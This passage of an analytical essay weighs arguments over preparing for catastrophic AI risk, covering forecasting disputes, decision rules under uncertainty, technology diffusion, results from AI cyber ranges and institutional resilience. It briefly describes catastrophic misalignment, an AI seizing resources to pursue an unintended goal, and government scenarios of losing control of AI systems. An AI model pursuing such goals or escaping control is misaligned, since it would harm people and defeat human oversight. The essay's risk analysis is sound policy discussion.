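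These points are good reasons to distrust any single figure, and perhaps to suspect that published figures are too high, but they do not show that the true probability is low. Forecasters who disagree a hundredfold can still agree on a decision, because they only need to know whether p is above the break-even probability. If extinction counts as a $100 trillion loss, as in the earlier example, a $1 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would break even at 0.01 per cent. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the risk far above that. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both medians are guesses, but then the claim that the risk is below 0.01 per cent would also be a guess.

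### Speculative and stochastic risk

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two sources of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, but astronomers had not measured its path precisely enough to tell, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how events might unfold, and more observation is unlikely to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this second kind stochastic. They call a risk speculative if its true level might turn out to be zero once more is known.

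Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, is a speculative risk. The standard example is a system that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. They doubt that anyone would give so much power to a system that took instructions so literally, since it would already have failed in less important jobs. They expect researchers to find out whether the assumptions behind such stories hold for real systems.

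The distinction helps in deciding what to study, because money spent on measurement may remove a speculative risk from the list. But it does not make a 2 per cent chance smaller. If a mission to deflect YR4 had needed to start before the new measurements came in, planners would have had to act on the 2 per cent, because although the asteroid was certain either to hit or to miss, they could not yet have known which.

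*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, whose members include Alexander, raises two objections. The first is that the distinction is incoherent. Nobody has an objective probability of nuclear war, either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a probability of either zero or 100 per cent. Some unknown fact might also settle either question, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents with goals.

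The group concedes that AI is the harder case but calls this a difference of degree. The difference is considerable. The upper quartile for nuclear war is 2.5 times the lower one, while for AI extinction the experts' upper quartile was 48 times the lower, although the questions and the forecasters differed. The objection therefore shows that the two kinds of risk can't be sharply divided, but Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that estimates for AI are much less reliable. The group's charge of inconsistency is harder for them to answer. They want governments to take seriously the danger that AI will erode social trust, even though nobody has a precise model of that danger or can be sure that it isn't zero.

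### Growthers and base-raters

The group's second objection is that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the distinction were coherent. As evidence, it cites Cowen's early March 2020 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Bill Gates Is Really Worried About the Coronavirus. Here's Why*, which described two camps. The "growthers" noticed that cases seemed to double about every seven days. At that rate, a hundred cases become about 100,000 in ten weeks, so a health system can look safe until shortly before it is overwhelmed. The "base-raters" asked how often such things had happened before. Major pandemics had been rare in recent times, and the SARS and Ebola outbreaks had largely petered out. The base-raters accepted the growth curves but still thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they could not say exactly why.

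Cowen acknowledged that the base-raters' method often beats expert judgement, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found, because most of the world does not change quickly. But the method had also failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis and the election of Donald Trump. Cowen wrote that he did not know which camp was wiser and that his concerns were rising. In 2020, then, he grew more worried despite his uncertainty, but in 2023 he gave uncertainty as a reason to resist worry about AI.

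The AI Futures Project says that governments in early 2020 should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty. It anticipates the complaint that it picked a scare that came true and ignored others that did not, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It replies that it wants people to stop treating great uncertainty as proof of safety, which does not require them to believe every warning.

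That answer is sound, but the comparison with Narayanan and Kapoor is inexact. The base-raters relied on a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a useful one exists for AI. The growthers also had daily case counts, while forecasters of extinction have no partial cases to count. The column offers better evidence on preparation, because Cowen noted that American hospitals had little surge capacity since many medical professionals plan for typical cases. A health official could have seen the value of spare beds without deciding whether the base-raters or the growthers were right.

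### Choosing without a probability

Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. One way to choose then is the minimax-regret rule. For each possible outcome, the decision-maker finds the option that would do best. The regret of any other option is how much worse it would do under that outcome. The decision-maker then picks the option whose largest regret across all outcomes is smallest.

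Suppose a government can do nothing, pay for cheap preparations such as plans and drills, or restrict the technology. The losses below are invented, on a scale where facing the scenario unprepared is a loss of 100.

| Option | Loss if the scenario occurs | Loss if it does not | Regret if it occurs | Regret if it does not | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
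| Cheap readiness | 60 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Restriction | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the scenario occurs, restriction does best, with a loss of 30. Doing nothing loses 100, so its regret is 70. If the scenario does not occur, doing nothing is best, and restricting the technology has a regret of 40. Readiness has the smallest maximum regret, and this comparison doesn't require anyone to estimate the scenario's probability.

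The best choice depends on the figures. If restriction caused a loss of only 20 when the scenario failed to arrive, its maximum regret would fall to 20, making it the best option. Restriction would also be best if readiness were less effective and left a loss of 75, since the regret of readiness would then be 45. If both measures left a loss of 99, doing nothing would be best, with a maximum regret of 1, compared with 2 for readiness and 40 for restriction. Inaction would be best in that case because the measures barely work, not because the probability is unknown.

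A middle course can be more ambitious than the one in the table. Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, compares the choice to the pandemic argument between permanent lockdown and no limits. The better course was to speed up vaccines as much as possible and rely on masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. He wants a similar crash programme for AI alignment. If such a programme cost 20 and brought the total loss in the scenario down to 45, its maximum regret would be 20, lower than that of any option in the table.

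The standard criticism of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. For example, we could add a total ban to the original table, with a loss of 10 if the scenario occurs and 95 if it does not. The ban has the highest maximum regret, at 95. But it lowers the smallest loss in the scenario from 30 to 10, so the maximum regret of readiness rises to 50, while that of restriction stays at 40. Restriction now has the lowest maximum regret, although the losses from restriction and readiness have not changed. A campaigner for restriction could therefore change the choice just by proposing a ban.

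The rule also ignores how plausible a scenario is, so the plague described by the stranger in the pub would count as much as an ordinary flu season. With one preparation to consider, the regret of doing nothing is eL − C and the regret of preparing is C, so the rule favours preparing whenever C/(eL) is below one half. The cost-loss rule gives the same result when p is 50 per cent, which is Alexander's figure for total ignorance, so leaving out the probability brings back the problems with that figure.

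A safer method is to find the range of probabilities over which each option is best. With the losses in the table, readiness has the lowest average loss when p is between about 5 and 56 per cent, so a government could choose it while very unsure of p. A doubter who prefers to do nothing has to believe that p is below about 5 per cent, and the claim that nobody can know p gives no reason to believe that. If readiness cost a tenth as much and protected as well, the doubter would have to believe that p was below about half a per cent.

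Narayanan and Kapoor don't think uncertainty justifies neglect. "Our view isn't that they should do nothing," they write of governments in *AI as Normal Technology*. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they believe these would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should also have to help if the risk is high. This demand is fair and makes the case for readiness stronger than the case for either extreme. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central.

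## The claim that technological change is gradual

People who distrust estimates of catastrophe may still forecast gradual change, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for AI's effect on the economy. In this argument, "gradual" can mean that change is smooth, with no sudden jumps; that it is slow, taking many years; or that it is manageable, because people can respond faster than the damage builds up.

Of the claims that change is smooth, slow or manageable, only the last bears directly on preparation. A smooth change can be over within a year, and a slow one can still do harm before a remedy is ready, for example if the harm takes twenty years to build up and the remedy takes thirty. Evidence that change is smooth or slow therefore doesn't contradict a destabilising scenario until someone compares the pace of change with the time a remedy would take.

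### A smooth curve with little warning

Suppose AI systems' skill at breaking into computer networks becomes dangerous at some critical level, and that this skill doubles every four months. It doubles three times a year, so it is at one eighth of the critical level a year before reaching it, and at half four months before. The table compares this with a skill that doubles every four years.

| Time before the critical level | Share of that level, doubling every four months | Share of that level, doubling every four years |
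|---|---|---|
| Four years | 0.02% | 50% |
| Two years | 1.6% | 71% |
| One year | 12.5% | 84% |
| Four months | 50% | 94% |

Neither curve contains a jump, but people who start preparing when the skill is at half the critical level have four years on the slower curve and four months on the faster one. If the skill doubles every d months and a preparation takes T months to work, they must start by the time the skill reaches 2^(−T/d) of the critical level. On the faster curve, a preparation that takes a year must start by one eighth of the critical level, when the systems may still look harmless.

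An overestimate of the technology also delays the danger by less on the faster curve. If the skill is only an eighth of what experts thought, the danger comes one year later than expected on the faster curve and twelve years later on the slower one.

A doubter can correctly reply that nothing doubles forever. Anyone who has reason to think the skill will level off below the critical level should lower p, the probability of the scenario. But that reason has to be about what will stop the growth, and the smoothness of the curve so far is no evidence that anything will.

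### How often technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated 2020) looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts measured each advance by how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new reading of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year jump. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

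They found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and resulted from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of some 7,000 years.

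These figures probably overstate how common jumps are. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, so its sample is heavily skewed towards jumps. The size of some jumps also depends on the shape of the curve the researchers expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that one.

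The record favours doubters who expect AI to improve without large jumps. The study covered two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. But the method compares each trend with its own past rate, so it can't show that a trend is slow. If a skill already doubles every four months, a ten-year jump would mean thirty extra doublings at once, or roughly a billionfold improvement, so a sudden thousandfold improvement would fall well short of the threshold.

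Jumps are also a poor guide to how much a technology matters. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Penicillin, an important treatment for syphilis, caused no jump in the trend of American deaths from the disease.

Steady progress in a technology can also have sudden effects. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that the fastest ocean liners reached a few years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range without affecting the transatlantic record until 1919, when one had the range to fly across and averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A similar jump came in 1957, when ballistic missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon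 from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. People watching only the delivery time would have had no warning of this, but Grace thinks that people watching the progress of rockets could have foreseen it.

Grace also noticed that trends often speed up when they jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a technology jump should expect to have less time to prepare for later advances than the old trend implied.

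### How long electricity and computers took to spread

A technology can improve quickly and still take decades to change the economy. Thomas Edison's company opened a large power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity for a long time. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to capital and labour for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 the rate was over 5 per cent.

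Factory owners had good reasons to delay. They had designed their buildings around steam or water power, which drove the machines through heavy shafts and belts, and it did not pay to scrap a plant that still worked. Many used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. David and Wright also attribute part of the surge in productivity to changes in the labour market after mass immigration from Europe ended.

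This history supports doubters who expect a long delay, but gives them less reason to expect slow change afterward. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s. Countries that start later can also skip some of the delay. By 1930, Japan had gone further than the United States in electrifying its factories, using technology borrowed from abroad.

Whether newer technologies spread faster depends on what researchers measure. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this research to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years. The average was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Part of this decline reflects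 the limits of the data, since figures that end in 2023 cannot show a forty-year delay for a mobile network technology launched in 2009. Some newer technologies also spread slowly. Solar power, which dates from 1954, took an average of 56 years.

Those delays show when a technology reached a country, which may be long before most firms there rely on it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, measured each technology's share of equipment in American industry and found that computers were spreading more slowly than electricity had. They dated each era from the year the technology reached a 1 per cent share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Electricity's share levelled off after about 35 years. The share for computers was still rising at the start of the twenty-first century, and they made up a smaller part of firms' capital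 than electric machinery had at the same stage. Counting how many people have tried an AI tool is therefore not enough to show how quickly AI is changing the economy.

### The dispute over diffusion

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the history of electricity to AI. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt a product, and diffusion, the wider spread of its use. A sudden improvement in methods doesn't necessarily have a sudden economic effect, because each later stage has its own speed limit.

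Safety concerns slow the spread of AI where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or prospects, such as scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a sepsis-detection tool from the health software company Epic. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

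Developers also need time to learn from the real world. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand road trials only as fast as safety allowed. Even where errors matter less, people are slow to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

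The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of change. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be slow to install sepsis software, and the group thinks most of this use bypassed the doctors' institutions. The group also doubts that two decades of work on self-driving cars shows a fixed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only reflect how much data current AI systems need, and that amount could fall.

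The group's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using AI, so little stops them from using each new model for their own research. The scenario doesn't require a sudden jump either. The group compares the growth it expects to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

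The figure for doctors is weak evidence, since a doctor who once asked ChatGPT to check a treatment plan may count the same as one who relies on it daily. But the group is right that the average user does not determine every effect. Mass unemployment would require most employers to reorganise their work, so Narayanan and Kapoor's history of factories is a good guide to how fast it could happen. A rapid acceleration of AI research, however, would require only a few companies to reorganise theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so it does not address that part of the scenario.

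### Evidence from 2026

Programming provides good evidence of slow effects because generative AI has advanced furthest there. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, so the study compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of code changes developers recorded by 180 per cent. But it raised the number of projects they worked on by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases (packaged versions of a program) by 30 per cent. Across four large software marketplaces, the number of new applications generally rose, but their total use in the first three months did not.

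Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human effort. If so, even unlimited automatic coding would raise final output by only a finite amount. Broader economic figures also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. In May, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, Thompson (2026) observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent.

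The figure for releases leaves out some of what matters most to the AI Futures Project. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents cannot release software directly. The study also excludes software that companies write only for internal use, which would include much of the code an AI company uses in its research. So human bottlenecks are slowing software releases, but it is unclear how much they slow AI research.

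AI capabilities have changed much faster than these economic figures. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a score of 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

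Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call this progress in methods, since firms do not reorganise just because a model scores highly on a reasoning test. The rise in scores may also make the improvement look more sudden than it was. A model that can almost solve a puzzle may score no better than one that is nowhere near, just as aeroplanes did not affect the Atlantic crossing record until they could fly the whole way.

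The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks, which is closer to a real harm. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

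The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A well-defended company should therefore be harder to attack. The two networks also differ, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from these results. But an organisation that began a two-year security programme when the small network was compromised in April would have been only a third of the way through by December.

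### Attackers do not wait for organisations

Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would change the labour market slowly, but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in their reply, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", whereas their argument about jobs rests on how long firms take to build products and change the way people work. The danger of misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

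The evidence on diffusion therefore gives doubters reason to think sudden mass unemployment is less likely, but little reason to think the same of AI-assisted attacks. Some attacks do take time to prepare. People planning a biological attack need materials, equipment, and practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions, so AI may remove only some of the obstacles.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have made them a core part of their work. But during the transition, early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

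Slow diffusion can make such a transition more dangerous, because defenders often have to wait for organisations to change. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences. These organisations have to find money, train staff and replace old systems, and similar obstacles slow AI's effect on the economy. If attackers' skill doubles every four months and a hospital needs 20 months to secure its network, the hospital must start by the time that skill reaches one thirty-second of the dangerous level. A hospital that needs 28 months must start when it is below one hundredth.

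## The claim that institutions will cope

A hospital that secures its network too late may still get through an attack by working on paper and sending urgent patients elsewhere. Many doubters expect whole societies to manage in the same way, and Bryan Caplan's confidence in "mighty social forces" is one version of this view. As an argument for not preparing, it needs three premises:

1. Institutions such as governments, markets and health services survived earlier shocks.
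2. The new shock will resemble the earlier ones in speed, scale and spread.
3. Institutions are robust whether or not anyone has prepared them.

Doubters usually defend the claim that institutions have survived past upheavals and leave the rest of their argument unstated. But if institutions survived because people had prepared them, their survival is a reason to prepare again.

### The record of recovery

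Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) found that most of the cities regained their former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. Nobody had to foresee the bombing for the cities to recover. The survivors still had their skills, and the harbours and plains that had drawn people there remained.

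Institutions can also improvise. In 2020, scientists and companies developed vaccines against a new virus within a year, while governments set up schemes to pay the wages of millions of idle workers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that officials built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic rather than beforehand. A doubter can fairly add that people facing a real emergency know more about it than planners who had to guess.

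Institutions' record of coping with upheaval looks better or worse depending on what counts as survival. European civilisation survived the First World War, but the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires did not. A scenario needs to involve only failures of that kind to be destabilising. Recovery also doesn't undo the losses that came before it, as in Japan, where cities were rebuilt after hundreds of thousands of their inhabitants had died in the Second World War.

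Some of the successes were also nearly disasters. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov had to talk his submarine's captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, out of launching a nuclear torpedo. If Arkhipov had failed, there might be few historians left to study the crisis. An unbroken record of surviving nuclear crises is therefore weaker evidence that institutions will cope than it looks, for the same reason that the earth's long survival was weak evidence about the Brookhaven accelerator.

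### Who had prepared

Much of the robustness that institutions appear to have took years of work to build. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Computer security recovered from the early internet worms because companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at issuing fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan are more confident than most that society can absorb AI, but they say that the equivalent defences for hospitals and power grids "are not automatic" and need investment and planning.

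If preparation matters, well-prepared countries should suffer less when a shock arrives. The pandemic tested this. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the *Global Health Security Index*, which scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second with 77.9. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, points out that Britain ranked ahead of Japan and South Korea. Both went on to have far fewer deaths per person than Britain or the United States. The index had concluded that no country was fully prepared, including the top two.

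Researchers disagree about whether preparedness scores predicted how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found no clear link between the scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of the disease, and to count deaths more completely. After adjusting for both, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma et al., 2023) found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, though the United States still did much worse than its score implied.

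The dispute remains open. The earlier study had also allowed for age, and some of Ledesma's co-authors had helped to produce the index. But neither result would help the doubter much. If the scores did predict deaths, robustness depends partly on preparation. If they didn't, even a country with the highest score in the world couldn't be sure its institutions would cope. A doubter could take the lack of a link to mean that preparation barely works, so that e, the share of the loss it prevents, is very small. However, the index mostly recorded laws, plans and facilities, so the finding would be evidence against that kind of preparation and leave open whether other kinds work better.

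### Britain's pandemic planning

A country can prepare for years and still be unready, as Britain was for Covid-19. A senior official told the House of Lords committee that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Parliament, 2021) that other countries had regarded the British approach to risk as a model. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

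British officials planned around a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each type of risk. In 2019, the scenario for pandemic influenza was 820,000 deaths. The scenario for any other new infectious disease was 200 deaths and 2,000 other casualties, because the health department had based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which never became a pandemic. COVID-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in Britain.

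Several witnesses told the inquiry that nobody could have foreseen such a pandemic. Hallett disagreed, because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. Katharine Hammond, the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat, offered a better defence. She said it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. They aimed instead to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. That aim was sensible, but the planners left out a system for testing, tracing and isolating people that could expand in an emergency, even though many different diseases would have required one.

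The influenza scenario left out anything the government might do to stop the disease from spreading, so planners treated mass illness as inevitable and concentrated on coping with it. The government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, had told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment inconsistently when deciding how to prevent emergencies, and he raised the matter twice more the following year. No one had properly assessed the harm that emergency measures could do, either. Between February and April 2020, the British economy shrank by a quarter, partly because of the lockdown.

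Some of the preparation behind Britain's reputation may never have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, government risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, but the government did not provide one, and Hallett was not satisfied that there had ever been one.

Hallett says that better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost, but doesn't estimate how much. The inquiry is therefore strong evidence that well-regarded institutions can be fragile, but weaker evidence of how much a better plan would have helped. It also isn't clear that Britain has fixed the problem. In November 2026, the House of Lords' *Are we ready?* said that the government "appears complacent" and that most plans cover a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, instead of several that set one another off.

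### A two-year view of danger

The same danger can look negligible or pressing depending on how many years an assessment covers. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year. If that figure stays constant, the chance is about 6 per cent over two years, 14 per cent over five and 46 per cent over twenty. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Martin Rees objected that the likelihoods in the published risk register covered only the next two years. He said the threats from engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks were surely rising, so the government should plan perhaps 20 years ahead.

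Mengesha and colleagues say that the national assessment still excludes emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, however, officials assess malicious risks, such as attacks, over two years, but accidents and natural hazards over five. An AI attack that will become possible in three years has almost no chance of happening in the next two, so it may not appear in the register. If the defence takes three years to build, officials who wait for the danger to appear there will start too late.

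The UK government has partly filled the gap. Its *Chronic risks analysis*, the first government assessment designed for medium and long-term risks, covers 26 of them. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that AI was among them (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He added that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes scenarios where people lose control of AI systems. In July, the government added seven risks to the national register, including new cyber threats and interference in democracy (Defence Online 2026). But Mengesha and colleagues object that treating AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly, is a poor basis for planning for a sudden AI crisis.

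### Why governments underprepare

Voters give governments little reason to correct these failures without outside pressure, though a doubter might expect the expense of disasters to be reason enough. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

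The Lords committee cited research putting the average return lower, at about four to one. Even at that rate, the benefit would probably go to a later government than the one that spent the money. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the committee that any one major risk is unlikely to materialise during a government's term, and that the public may see preparing for a disaster that never comes as a waste. Appointing a minister for resilience might not help much. The former minister Oliver Letwin told the committee that such a minister would be too junior to persuade the prime minister and the Treasury to spend more on "something that is not happening".

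These incentives don't make preparation impossible. Governments maintain armies through long periods of peace, partly because defence ministries argue for them every year. Hallett wants governments to treat preparing for civil emergencies in much the same way. But few of the bodies responsible for unfamiliar technologies have a defence ministry's influence, so doubters can't assume that somebody in government is already preparing.

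Walport described an opposite incentive, which is that the public blames regulators who fail to prevent a harm but not those who block something beneficial. A government may therefore spend too little on hospitals and emergency planning while being too quick to ban things. Doubters who fear excessive restrictions have good reason to worry about that bias, but it is no reason to oppose spare hospital beds.

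### Whether the next shock will resemble earlier ones

Even if institutions had coped well with every past shock, a new technology could bring a different kind. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

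Bostrom's main example is an imaginary world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard enough to produce that governments can try to control them. Before scientists studied the physics, they did not know that bombs would be so difficult to make. Institutions survived the nuclear age partly through diplomacy and deterrence, but they were also lucky that the materials were scarce.

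Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people change how the world is governed. By devastation, he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. He thinks civilisation is exposed because states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and at least a few people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. He doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

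One objection is that an imaginary bomb is no evidence that black balls exist. The record of past inventions is some evidence that they are rare, but it doesn't show that the future is safe. If people had drawn a thousand balls at random without finding a black one, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 were black. But if the share were 3 in 1,000, the next thousand draws would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. People would also have found no black balls if the urn held none. Neither the doubter nor Bostrom can therefore get a firm estimate from the record, especially since future inventions may not come from the same urn as past ones.

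Another objection is that one invention can reduce the danger of another. A vaccine can make a virus less dangerous, and defenders can often use programs that find software flaws better than attackers because, as Kapoor and Narayanan note, they have fuller access to their own systems. This is a good reason to doubt that a dangerous technology must devastate civilisation. But somebody has to develop the defence and put it in place in time, so the objection doesn't support the premise that institutions are robust without preparation.

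Bostrom's possible remedies have attracted the strongest criticism. They include constant surveillance of the whole population and a much more powerful form of global government. Such powers could produce a lasting tyranny, as Bostrom acknowledges. That danger raises C, the cost of preparing in the cost-loss rule, for one extreme kind of preparation. It doesn't make a black ball less likely, and it hardly applies to measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders.

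The speed of the shock could also make it unfamiliar, even if no single invention is exceptionally dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which a century of technology is compressed into a decade. On that schedule, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger comes from technology speeding up while human thought, negotiation and learning do not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. They compare the mismatch to a century in which technology advances at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

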